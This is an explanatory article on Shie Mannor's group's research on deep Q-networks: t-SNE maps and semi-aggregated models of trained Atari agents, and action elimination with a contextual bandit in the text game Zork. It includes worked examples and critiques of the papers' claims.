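# Shie Mannor on interpretability and action elimination in deep Q-networks

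## Deep Q-networks and the two papers

Shie Mannor works at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. In 2016 and 2018, his group published two papers on deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate how much future reward each available action will bring. The AI laboratory DeepMind had introduced DQNs and trained them to play Atari video games from screen pixels. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016) examined what a DQN has learned once it can play. In *Learn What Not to Learn*, Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018) studied which actions an agent can stop considering while it is still learning, and tested their method on Zork, a text adventure game from the late 1970s played by typing commands.

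The two papers offer different kinds of evidence. In 2016, Mannor and his coauthors observed networks that had finished training. In 2018, he and his coauthors changed the training itself and supported the change with a proof and comparisons between agents. Both papers treat the numbers in a network's last hidden layer as a description of the agent's situation, because of how a DQN computes its estimates.

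### States, actions and Q-values

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, the state is roughly what the screen shows, the actions are the moves of the paddle, and the reward is the change in the score. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

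A reward may come long after the action that earned it, so the agent needs a way to compare whole streams of rewards. The usual device is a discount factor, written γ, a number below 1 by which each further step into the future reduces the weight of a reward. A stream r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is then worth

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The Atari networks used γ = 0.99, so a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now. Each step lasts four frames and the games run at 60 frames a second, so 100 steps take under seven seconds.

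The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally from then on. An agent with exact Q-values could follow an optimal policy by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state, without any planning. Exact Q-values satisfy a consistency condition called the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the reward it brings plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

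Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, turns this condition into a procedure. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates, acts, and after each step moves one estimate a little way towards what the step has just revealed:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a step size. Suppose an agent in a maze stands at a junction and its current estimate for going left is 2.0. It goes left, collects a reward of 1, and reaches a corridor where its estimates are 3.0 for walking on and 0.5 for turning back. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7. The old estimate was 1.7 below the target, so the agent raises it by a tenth of that, to 2.17, and leaves the rest of its table unchanged.

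The 3.0 in this sum is also an estimate. If later experience in the corridor raises it to 4.0, the target for going left at the junction rises to 4.6 on the next visit, so information about a reward spreads backwards to the actions that lead to it. Errors spread the same way, and taking the maximum makes them worse because it tends to select estimates that are too high. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) calculated the size of this effect for a simple case in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. If all the actions in a state have the same true value, and the estimates have independent random errors distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, the highest of m estimates exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for four and 0.89 for eighteen, the most that any of the Atari games offers.

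Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that the effect also occurs in practice, finding overestimates in all 49 Atari games they tested. They then changed only the target, using one set of weights to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value, and the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human reference level. A DQN's value estimates are therefore an imperfect guide to how well a game will go, which matters to anyone who reads them from a trained network. Overestimation is also one reason Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues want to take the maximum over fewer actions.

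During training, the agent takes a random action with some probability, because if it always took its highest-valued action it would never find out that it had misjudged the others. In the Atari experiments, this probability fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps. Random choice soon tries every action when there are only four, but it wastes many attempts when there are more than a thousand typed commands, many of them pointless in any given room.

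### What a DQN adds

A table of Q-values works for a small maze but not for Atari, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same screens twice and would have to learn each one from scratch. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters over an image to detect local patterns. What the network learns from one screen carries over to similar screens. They began with seven games, and DeepMind's larger version of February 2015 covered 49. In most later work, "DQN" refers to the 2015 version.

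The network takes as input the last four frames of the game, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. It needs several frames because a single one would not show which way the ball is moving. Three convolutional layers of 32, 64 and 64 filters process the frames, a layer of 512 units combines the results, and an output layer gives one Q-value for each action. The network can therefore value every action in a single pass, while some earlier designs needed a separate pass for each. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the same kind of target as in the maze example.

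Doing this naively tends to go wrong for two reasons. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so the network would learn from long runs of almost the same example. The network's current policy also determines what data it trains on next. Mnih and colleagues pointed out that if moving left looks best, the training data soon come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, and if the preference then switches to the right, the data shift too. This can create a feedback loop in which the weights get stuck or diverge.

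Experience replay addresses both problems. The agent stores its most recent million transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and every four steps it trains on 32 of them drawn at random. Each transition can also be used in many updates. Kumaran and Hassabis, who helped build the 2015 system, reported in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off.

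The other stabilising device is the target network. In the maze example, raising the value of "left at the junction" did not change the corridor's values. In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so each update also changes the values used to compute the next target. DeepMind therefore computed the targets with a second, frozen copy of the network, which it refreshed only every 10,000 steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the combination of replay and the frozen copy with making the learning stable.

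Scores differ enormously between games. The human reference score is 9.3 in Pong and 69,571 in Private Eye, so a learning rate that suits one would work badly in the other. DeepMind therefore clipped every reward during training to the range between −1 and 1, which keeps the errors to a similar size across games. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that the agent then cannot tell large rewards from small ones. Because a 100-point prize and a 1-point brick both count as 1, the network learns to score often, even though it is evaluated on the points it earns.

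The 2015 system used one architecture and one set of training parameters for all 49 games. It outperformed earlier machine learning methods in 43 of them, and in more than half it reached over 75% of the level of a professional human tester. In Breakout the network scored 401 against a human reference of 32, partly by digging a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it scored 5,286 against a human reference of 20,182, and in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, it scored zero. These scores measure how well a network plays but don't explain how it plays. Breakout and Seaquest are two of the three games that Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor later examined.

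### The last hidden layer

The step from the 512 units to the Q-values is the simplest in the whole network. Write φ(s) for the 512 numbers that the layer produces in state s, its activations. The value of each action is then just a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

Q(s, a) = wₐ · φ(s) + bₐ

Each action has its own weights wₐ, but all actions use the same φ(s), so anything in the four input frames that affects the choice of action must do so through these 512 numbers. Through training, the network learns to compress the 28,224 input pixel values into φ(s), from which a weighted sum can estimate the value of every action. If two screens produce nearly the same φ(s), the network assigns nearly the same value to each action in both, however different the screens look to a person.

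Two states can have the same Q-values but quite different activations. In a game with 18 actions, the output layer depends on at most 18 independent combinations of the 512 numbers, so activations can differ in all the remaining directions without affecting what the agent does. The agent therefore may not act on a distinction that the network computes and that is visible in its activations.

*Graying the black box* records these activations while a trained network plays, and maps them in two and three dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps near neighbours close together. *Learn What Not to Learn* uses activations from a second network, which the agent trains on text alongside the DQN to predict whether the game will reject an action as useless. A weighted sum of the 300 activations in this network's last hidden layer, together with a measure of its uncertainty, determines which actions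 the DQN may ignore. The sum has the same form as the formula above, but estimates uselessness instead of value.

### Authors, versions and stated aims

Tom Zahavy is the first author of both papers. Zahavy, Nir Ben-Zrihem and Mannor presented the first at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York in June 2016. An extended version followed in April 2017 and lists Ben-Zrihem as Nir Baram. It adds the Semi-Aggregated Markov Decision Process (SAMDP), a small model of the agent's play that an algorithm builds from clusters of game states. The conference paper relies instead on people inspecting the maps.

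The two versions also interpret some of the maps differently. In Pacman, a brick is worth 1 point, a bonus brick 5, and an occasional bonus box 100. The maps showed that the network grouped together the states in which the box was visible, but gave them a low value. In 2016 the authors took this as a sign that the agent had not yet learned the right value function. A reviewer for ICML asked whether the network had trained on clipped rewards, since that should affect the analysis, and in the 2017 version the authors attribute the low value to clipping. The later explanation is better, because a network that receives 1 for both the box and a brick gets no extra reward from which to learn that the box is worth more. However, clipping explains only why the states with the box were not valued above others, not why they were valued below them.

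The second paper appeared in 2018 at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences. Zahavy, Matan Haroush and Nadav Merlis contributed equally to it, and Daniel Mankowitz of DeepMind and Mannor were co-authors. Mannor had already proposed a way to eliminate actions in 2003, with Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour, in which an agent drops actions whose estimated values are almost certainly too low. In the 2018 method, the agent instead learns from the game's own feedback about useless commands.

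In the 2017 version, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor explained why they wanted to interpret trained networks. When a deep network performs badly, the cause is hard to find and a remedy is even harder. They thought that a designer who understood the learned policy could debug it, and might also design better algorithms to address the weaknesses found. They also noted the growing interest in using deep reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and medicine, and held that people would first need more confidence about what an agent is learning. The motive for the 2018 paper was narrower and more practical. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues had in mind power grids and traffic control, where an agent may face millions of possible actions at every step, and conversational assistants, whose actions are sentences.

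Mannor returned to debugging and interpretability in *Towards Deployable RL* (2023), an opinion piece written with Aviv Tamar, also of the Technion. They argued that most research in the field focuses on faster learning on made-up benchmarks like Atari and neglects what a working system needs, such as stability, testability, ease of debugging and interpretability. They proposed that researchers work instead on "challenges", problems whose solution has value regardless of which algorithm solves them.

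## Observation: maps of trained networks in three Atari games

In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues drew t-SNE maps that place two game states close together if a trained DQN gives them similar last-layer activations. Mannor had worked on similar maps before, in *Learning Embedded Maps of Markov Processes* (Engel and Mannor, 2001), which presented an algorithm that lays out the states of a random process in two dimensions according to how the process moves between them. The 2016 maps instead use distances between the features a network has learned, so they depict the network as well as the game.

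### From recorded games to a map

The authors trained a DQN on each of three games, Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, and recorded 120,000 states from each network's play. For every state they saved the 512 activations, the Q-values and the screen. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most, reduced the 512 activations to 50 numbers. t-SNE then gave each state a position in two dimensions, or in three when the authors wanted to draw movement.

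For each state i, t-SNE first turns the distances to all other states into shares of closeness that add up to 1:

p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two sets of numbers, and σᵢ determines how far the neighbourhood of state i extends. The algorithm adjusts σᵢ until every state has the same effective number of neighbours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), a companion paper on the same three games, uses 30. t-SNE then computes similar shares for the points on the map and moves the points until the two sets of shares match as closely as possible. Because distant states have shares close to zero, the map preserves neighbourhoods much better than long distances.

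The map has no labels, so the authors wrote programs to extract features from the game screen, such as the ball's position, the number of missing bricks or the oxygen level. They then coloured the points by each feature in turn. They could also click on a point to see its screen, and step forwards or backwards through the game to follow play across the map.

Each screen came with a saliency map, which shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the value estimate. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, lists the 2016 paper under saliency maps, although most of the 2016 paper's findings come from the coloured t-SNE maps.

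### What the agents do

In Breakout, one region of the map consists of three clusters in which the agent is digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. In one cluster the ball is on its way to the tunnel, in another it is on the right of the screen, and in the third it is bouncing back after hitting bricks. The estimated value rises as the bricks in the tunnel disappear and is highest when the tunnel opens. Once the agent enters this region, it stays there until the tunnel opens, and every path out passes through a single point on the three-dimensional map. These paths lead to the clusters in which the agent tries to keep the ball above the wall, where it scores quickly without risk of losing the ball.

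Zahavy and colleagues identified the digging as an option, a stretch of behaviour with its own starting conditions, policy and stopping conditions. But some of this pattern would appear with any player who opens a tunnel. Bricks do not come back until the wall is gone, so the player passes only once from states without a tunnel to states with one, whether or not digging is a separate skill.

A bug in the emulator, the program that runs the old game on a modern computer, sometimes lets the ball through before the tunnel is complete. These states form their own cluster, with values as high as those in the other tunnel clusters. The authors concluded that the network's representation reflects the dynamics of the game and not only its pixels. The high values support this to some extent, since the network predicts many points even though the tunnel is unfinished. But the ball's position is also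 visible on the screen, so the network may have learned only that a ball above the wall is worth a lot.

The Breakout map also revealed a weakness in the agent. Colouring the map by time showed that the agent keeps returning to the same states once only a few bricks are left, because the ball bounces in a fixed pattern without hitting any of the remaining bricks.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers before the oxygen runs out. Surfacing with six divers earns a bonus, surfacing with one to five only refills the oxygen, and surfacing with none costs a life. The network scored far below human experts. The authors put expert scores at about 100,000 points, five times the score of DeepMind's reference player.

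The Seaquest map divides mainly by oxygen level and by the number of divers on board. After picking up a diver, the agent keeps shooting until the oxygen is nearly gone, then rises and refuels. This sequence has two entry points on the map, depending on the oxygen level, and one exit. The agent has not learned the manoeuvre perfectly, because in another part of the map it surfaces before using up its oxygen. Without a diver, it rises as the oxygen falls and keeps shooting near the surface, but does not surface.

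The value estimates in Seaquest follow the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies. They do not rise when a diver is on board or within reach, or when the submarine is about to refuel. The agent never visits the bottom third of the screen and never carries more than two divers. A possible explanation is that shooting an enemy earns a reward immediately, while divers earn one only when the player delivers six of them, and reward clipping shrinks that bonus.

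The authors also thought that the agent had not understood what divers are for. They showed three saliency maps. In one, the network registers a diver but the agent shoots at it. In another, the network registers both a diver and an enemy, and in the third it misses the diver. Three screens are weak evidence for the claim, and the agent's behaviour partly contradicts it, since whether the agent surfaces depends on whether it has a diver.

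In Pacman, the agent collects the four bonus bricks in a fixed order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. A histogram of the times at which it reached each brick confirms this order independently of t-SNE. Each cluster on the map corresponds to a particular pattern of remaining bricks and part of the maze, and in one cluster the agent hides from the ghosts in the top-left corner. The authors concluded that the agent follows a policy based on location. A memorised route would look much the same, since Baram and colleagues treat the games as deterministic and had the agent choose at random only 5% of the time.

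Later agents have surpassed human scores in all three games, so the weaknesses on these maps are those of an early DQN.

### Initial states and score pixels

A DQN takes four frames as input, but a game begins with only one, so the system fills the missing frames with zeros. On the maps, these initial states lie in small zones of their own, and Zahavy and colleagues reported that the network gives them wrong values. They suggested repeating the first frame instead of adding zeros. Terminal states, for which the training target contains no future reward, all lie in one zone, as the researchers had hoped.

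The saliency maps also showed that the network's value estimates in Breakout were sensitive to the pixels of the displayed score. A wall is worth 448 points, and a player who clears it gets a second one, for a maximum of 896. The best networks of the time stopped at around 450, even though the second wall differs from the first only in the score displayed above it. The authors therefore suspected that the network had tied its knowledge of the game to the scores it had seen in training, and proposed training an agent without those pixels.

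A saliency map cannot settle this question because it measures the effect of tiny changes in brightness, not of a different score. Answering it requires changing the score and watching how the agent plays, as later researchers did. The fixed bouncing patterns may also explain part of the shortfall, because an agent caught in one stops clearing bricks before it reaches the second wall.

### How much a t-SNE map can show

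Three reviewers assessed the paper by Zahavy and colleagues for ICML. One found the results convincing but objected that the process was largely manual, since someone had to think of useful features, extract them and study screenshots. This reviewer also noted that related states often end up in several clusters with unclear borders. Another asked how the analysis differed from a t-SNE map in DeepMind's 2015 paper, and wanted the authors to carry out their suggestions, because an improved agent would show that the analysis was useful.

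The reviewers also questioned particular findings. One asked how the authors could tell that the values of initial states were wrong, and why they attributed a jump on one map to the change in score when an object had also disappeared from the screen. The 2017 version repeats the suggestions about initial states and score pixels without testing either.

t-SNE itself has a more general problem. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that data with barely separated clusters can produce exactly the same map as data with clearly separated ones. This is because adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each exponential in the formula for p(j | i) by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction.

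Suppose squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same one. Adding C = 1,000 makes the squared distances 1,001 and 1,009, so points in different clusters are only 0.4% further apart than points in the same one, but t-SNE still draws the same map.

Bergam and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The highest possible score is 1. They showed that a map with a perfect score can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to zero. If the data are first reduced by principal component analysis, as in the Atari study, the maps of well-separated and poorly separated data are no longer exactly equal. In tests with 1,000 artificial points, however, the maps still looked similar while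 the separation in the data varied widely. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) proves further results on how the method loses important features of data.

The Atari clusters could still be real. Earlier theorems guarantee that t-SNE will separate groups that are far apart in the original data. The proof also allows the barely separated data to have almost as many dimensions as points. The Atari data had 120,000 points in 50 dimensions, and that many points cannot all be nearly the same distance apart in so few dimensions. But the white gaps on the map do not measure how sharply the network distinguishes two situations.

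Other parts of the evidence do not depend on those gaps. Adding a constant to the squared distances leaves the order of each point's neighbours unchanged, and the authors took the oxygen level and the other features from the screen, not from the activations. If neighbouring points across the map share an oxygen level, the activations must carry information about oxygen. The transitions come from the recorded order of play, which t-SNE is not given. Anyone could confirm from replays that the agent tunnels on the left, takes the bonus bricks in a fixed order and avoids the bottom of the sea. The number of clusters, their borders and their interpretation as a hierarchy of skills have much weaker support.

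### Building the SAMDP

The SAMDP, the model of play that the 2017 version added, automates much of this manual work. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) presented an early version for Breakout and Pacman in *Visualizing Dynamics* and described it as work in progress. Baram and colleagues extended it to Seaquest and acknowledged that no quantitative evidence supported the claim to have seen skills on the first maps.

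Zahavy and colleagues explain the idea with an agent that walks through a maze to a ball and back again. The two journeys overlap, so clusters based on position mix them up and hide what the agent is doing. Drawing the return journey on a mirrored copy of the maze separates them, so that each cluster belongs to one journey. The researchers designed this separation by hand for the maze, but relied on the network's activations to provide it in the Atari games.

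The algorithm describes each Atari state by three numbers, its two t-SNE coordinates and the network's value estimate, and groups the states with a variant of K-means. Ordinary K-means assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. To assign a state, the variant compares each centre with all the states from w steps before it to w steps after it. With w = 2, a state near the border between two clusters tends to join the cluster nearest to the two states before it and the two after it.

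A skill in the SAMDP is a move from one cluster to another. The algorithm estimates its length, its reward and its probability from the recorded games, ignoring skills shorter than two steps and transitions with a probability below 0.1. The authors built models with 15 to 25 clusters and values of w from 1 to 7, and ranked them by four criteria:

- how closely the model's values match the network's
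- how compact the clusters are
- how rarely play crosses from one cluster to another
- how predictable the next cluster is

They then took the top few models from each ranking and lengthened the four lists until one model appeared in all of them.

The resulting model of Breakout largely agrees with the clusters the authors found by hand, and each cluster has few exits. Some of this simplicity comes from the procedure, which smooths over time, favours predictable transitions and deletes rare ones. As a check, the authors built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none scored better than the chosen model on any criterion. This shows that not just any grouping would do, but the test is easy to pass, because random clusters scatter consecutive frames across the whole model and almost any grouping of similar screens should beat them. Clusters made from raw pixels, or from the activations of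 an untrained network, would be a more demanding comparison.

The values in the model should satisfy a Bellman equation. If r lists the average rewards of the clusters, P holds the transition probabilities and k is the length of a skill, then

v = r + γᵏPv, and therefore v = (I − γᵏP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The 2017 version and both of the earlier SAMDP papers print a plus sign in place of the minus. The difference is large. If every skill lasts 10 steps and earns a reward of 1, and γ = 0.99, then γᵏ is about 0.90. The correct formula gives each cluster a value of about 10.5, and the printed one gives 0.53. The authors plotted the model's values against the network's average estimate in each cluster and found them very similar, which suggests a misprint and not a mistake in the calculation. The match is partly a product of selection, though, because closeness to the network's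 values was one of the criteria for choosing the model.

A second check used the rewards of whole games. In most clusters, the agent earned more reward in games where it more often made the move that the model rated best. The researchers then took the model's preferred moves from one set of games and compared them with the transitions in another set. The preferred moves were more similar to the transitions in the best games than to those in the worst.

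### The eject test

Zahavy and colleagues also used the SAMDP to detect when a game is going badly, so that a person could take over from the agent. They built the model from 100 games, and also estimated separate transition probabilities from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of these games. They then followed 60 new games across the clusters. As soon as the moves in a game became more likely under the low-scoring probabilities than under the high-scoring ones, they "ejected" and stopped counting that game.

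Baram and colleagues reported the average scores:

| Game | All test games | Games not ejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | 36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | 20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | 4.7% |

The paper calls these differences performance gains, but the agent did not play any game better. If four games score 100, 300, 500 and 700, their average is 400. Ejecting the first two raises the average of the remaining games to 600, an increase of 50%, although no game's score has changed. No human or second agent took over in the experiment, so it cannot show that a takeover would have helped.

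The test shows that the model can predict bad games, since the 60 games were new to it and the ones it flagged scored below average. The predictions were useful in Breakout but barely useful in Pacman. How well the model serves its intended purpose also depends on how early it gives a warning and whether a simpler signal, such as a drop in the network's own value estimate, would work as well.

### The internal-model claim

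The authors' main conclusion in 2017 was that a DQN learns an internal model of the game without being explicitly trained to. Ben Zrihem and colleagues had based this idea on the internal model principle in control theory, which holds that a system that solves a control task must contain a part that can predict the controlled system's behavior. They identified the SAMDP as the internal model.

The SAMDP is a model that an analyst fits to the agent's play by choosing a range of cluster numbers, grouping the states and counting the moves between groups in recorded games. The network does none of this. It outputs a list of values and does not predict the next state. An analyst could also fit a SAMDP to games played by a human or a simple script, if each state had a numerical description.

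The network itself contributes that description, and the clusters in it do follow the course of play. This is to be expected even if the network predicts nothing about future states, because successive frames look alike and Q-learning ties the value of each state to that of the next. States that follow one another therefore tend to have similar values, and value is one of the three numbers that the clustering uses. Better evidence for an internal model would be activations that predict where play goes next more accurately than the input frames and the chosen action alone.

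Baram and colleagues were more cautious in the paper than in its title. They called the SAMDP an approximation of the true dynamics and did not claim that the next cluster depends only on the current cluster and skill. They also warned that flaws in the clustering carry over to the skills, and that the model shows little about what the agent does within a skill. Their results support the narrower claim that a DQN's activations and values group game states well enough for an observer to summarise its play and, in Breakout and Seaquest at least, to anticipate when it will do badly.

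## Theory: when a learning agent can rule out an action

The Atari maps describe agents that have finished learning. In 2018, Mannor's group turned to agents that drop actions while they are still learning. An agent that wrongly drops an action stops trying it and may never discover the mistake. The theory of action elimination deals with how much evidence an agent needs before it drops an action.

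### Eliminating actions by their value

The idea comes from planning, where MacQueen proposed in 1966 a way for a planner who knows all the rewards and transition probabilities to discard actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy. In *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for Reinforcement Learning*, Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2003) adapted this to agents that learn by trial and error. Their agent keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every Q-value, calculated so that the true value very probably lies between them. If going left is worth between 4 and 6 and going right between 7 and 9, the agent can drop "left" without knowing either value exactly.

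The agent can also use these estimates to decide when to stop learning. Once each remaining action's upper and lower estimates are within ε(1 − γ)/2 of each other, the agent's policy is very probably within ε of the best possible. In tests on random problems with 20 states and 50 actions per state, the method needed about half as many samples as ordinary Q-learning when each action could lead to only three states, and about 40% fewer when each action could lead to any state.

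Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) expanded this work in a journal paper, *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning Problems*. It also covers problems with a single state, where the number of trials needed to drop an action grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between its average reward and that of the best action. If the gap is half as large, dropping the action takes about four times as many trials.

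Delayed rewards make elimination much slower. In one version of the 2003 algorithm, each estimate has a margin of

Vmax × √(ln(2|S||A|/δ) / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted probability of error. Vmax is the largest possible total reward, which equals the largest single reward divided by 1 − γ. Take 20 states, 50 actions, δ = 0.05 and rewards of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, Vmax is 100, and the margin falls below 1 only after about 106,000 trials of the same action in the same state. With γ = 0.8, Vmax is 5 and 265 trials are enough.

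The method also needs separate estimates for every state, as a table of Q-values does, so it doesn't work for Atari. Even-Dar and colleagues thought extending it to large state spaces was probably the most important next step.

### A separate signal for useless actions

In the 2018 paper, Zahavy and colleagues handled large state spaces differently. Their agent learns from an elimination signal, which is separate from the reward and equals 1 if the action just taken was useless in that state and 0 otherwise. In Zork, the signal is 1 when the game cannot parse a command or replies that the player cannot take an object.

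The paper distinguishes between valid and admissible actions. A valid action is one that the agent should not eliminate, and the paper assumes that every optimal action is valid. Validity depends only on the game and its signal. An admissible action is one that the algorithm has not eliminated. All actions are admissible at the start, and the algorithm eliminates some based on what the agent has learned. Ideally, only the valid ones remain.

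The authors estimated how many samples an agent wastes if it has to learn from rewards alone that an action is useless. Suppose a command earns nothing and leaves the state unchanged. Its only cost is a delay of one step, so if V is the value of acting optimally, the command is worth γV and the gap is (1 − γ)V. At γ = 0.99, the agent has to detect a difference of 1%. According to known lower bounds, detecting a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples. Substituting the gap gives

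1 / (V²(1 − γ)⁵)

The authors quote the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁵ for γ = 0.99, where it is 10¹⁰, but they trained on Zork with γ = 0.8, where it is only 3,125.

Even at a discount factor of 0.99, the figure of 10¹⁰ can be far too high because it leaves out V². If the agent could earn a reward of 1 at every step, V would be 100 and the estimate would fall to a million. The lower bounds also describe the hardest problems, in which random outcomes hide the difference between actions. The basic argument doesn't depend on the exact number, though, because the elimination signal arrives immediately and the difference between its values, 0 and 1, is the same at any discount factor.

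### The confidence rule

The agent cannot wait for feedback on every command in every room, so it has to generalise from one state to another. The 2018 method uses a linear contextual bandit, which predicts the immediate feedback for each action as a weighted sum of the state's features and measures how uncertain that prediction is. Write x for the features of the current state and θₐ for the estimated weights of action a. The agent eliminates a if

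θₐ · x − √(β xᵀVₐ⁻¹x) > ℓ

The first term is the predicted signal and the second is the width of the confidence interval. The matrix Vₐ records the states in which the agent has already tried the action:

Vₐ = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

The width is small if the agent has often tried action a in similar states and large if the current state is unfamiliar. The regularisation constant λ pulls the weights towards zero, so an action that the agent has never tried has a predicted signal of 0 and stays admissible. A larger β makes the agent more cautious about ruling out actions.

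The average signal is at most the threshold ℓ for a valid action and at least u, which is larger than ℓ, for an invalid one. Because these limits apply to averages, individual signals can be noisy. Zahavy and colleagues give the example of a conversational assistant that should avoid a sentence if 90% of listeners fail to understand it.

Suppose the game rejects a command every time in a single state with features of length 1, and let λ = 1, β = 1 and ℓ = 0.6. After n rejections, the predicted signal is n/(n + 1) and the width is 1/√(n + 1).

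| Rejections | Predicted signal | Width | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.707 | −0.207 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.408 | 0.425 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.316 | 0.584 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.302 | 0.608 |

The difference first exceeds 0.6 after 10 rejections, and the agent then eliminates the command. The paper's general bound on the number of attempts is 4β/(u − ℓ)² + 1, which is 26 for u = 1. The bound exceeds 10 because the proof allows the prediction to fall short of the true signal by the full width, while in the example the prediction is only 0.09 too low after 10 rejections.

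The rule can also eliminate the command in a second room where the agent has never tried it. Twelve rejections in the first room are enough if the features of the two rooms have a dot product of 0.99, but no number is enough if the dot product is 0.9, because part of the second room's description remains unfamiliar. The general bound doesn't capture this advantage because it limits the attempts in each state separately, and the authors note that a separate bandit in every state could probably achieve the same bound.

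### Proposition 1

When an agent learns Q-values and eliminates actions at the same time, each process affects the other's data. Eliminating an action changes which states the agent visits, and the Q-values change which actions it tries and receives feedback on. Proposition 1 of the 2018 paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Q-learning still converges to the optimal Q-values of all valid actions and the agent tries each invalid action in each state at most 4β/(u − ℓ)² + 1 times. If the signal is noisy, β grows during training, but the number of attempts grows only logarithmically.

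The proof first shows that the agent keeps every valid action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence intervals contain the true average signals for all actions at all times. A valid action has an average signal of at most ℓ, so the lower end of its interval cannot exceed ℓ and the agent never eliminates it. This holds for any sequence of states and actions, including those produced while Q-learning is changing the agent's behaviour.

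The actions that the agent eventually stops trying are all invalid, so they are strictly worse than the best action in their state. Removing them from the game doesn't change the value of any state. It doesn't change the Q-values of the remaining actions either, since these depend only on an action's reward and the value of the next state. From some point on, the agent is in effect playing this smaller game. It keeps trying every remaining action in every state, so the standard proof that Q-learning converges applies.

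The proposition rests on three assumptions:

- The features are fixed, and the average signal for each action is a weighted sum of them.
- The signal is correct, so an optimal action never has an average signal above ℓ.
- The agent visits every state and tries every action there infinitely often, unless it has eliminated that action.

The first two could both fail in a text game. Suppose a door opens only after an event elsewhere in the house, and the room's description is the same before and after. The agent would see identical features, but "open door" would be useless at first and necessary later. If the game rejected the command enough times early on, the agent could eliminate it permanently.

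### AE-DQN step by step

The action-elimination deep Q-network (AE-DQN) combines this rule with a DQN. It represents a state as the last four observations, each with up to 50 words from the game and 15 from the player's inventory. Each word is a list of 300 numbers, which makes 78,000 numbers in total. The DQN and a separate elimination network, both convolutional, take this input. The elimination network predicts the signal for every action, and its 300 last-layer activations are the features x in the confidence rule.

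At each step of training, AE-DQN does the following:

1. It applies the confidence rule to every action and keeps the admissible ones.
2. With a small probability it picks one of these at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest Q-value.
3. It carries out the action and stores the state, action, reward, elimination signal and next state in the replay memory.
4. It draws a batch of stored transitions and computes each target as the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value among the admissible actions in the next state.
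5. It adjusts the DQN towards these targets, and the elimination network towards the stored signals.
6. At regular intervals it refreshes the frozen copy of the DQN. At separate intervals it recomputes the features of the stored states, fits a new bandit for each action and uses the resulting weights as the last layer of a frozen copy of the elimination network.

Restricting the target in step 4 is as important as restricting the choice in step 2. Once the agent has eliminated an action in a state, the DQN gets no new data about that action there, so its Q-value can drift to almost any value. If the target included all actions, one Q-value that is too high could inflate the estimates for the states that lead there. Having fewer actions also reduces the overestimation from taking a maximum, but this effect can be modest. In the simple case van Hasselt and colleagues calculated, going from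 1,000 actions to 10 lowers the average overestimate only from 0.998 to 0.818.

### Where the algorithm leaves the theorem

Proposition 1 doesn't cover AE-DQN as Zahavy and colleagues ran it, because it requires a form of Q-learning known to converge, and a DQN has no such guarantee. The features also change whenever the elimination network trains. Fitting a new bandit from time to time matches the weights to the current features, but the probability statement assumes that the features were fixed from the start.

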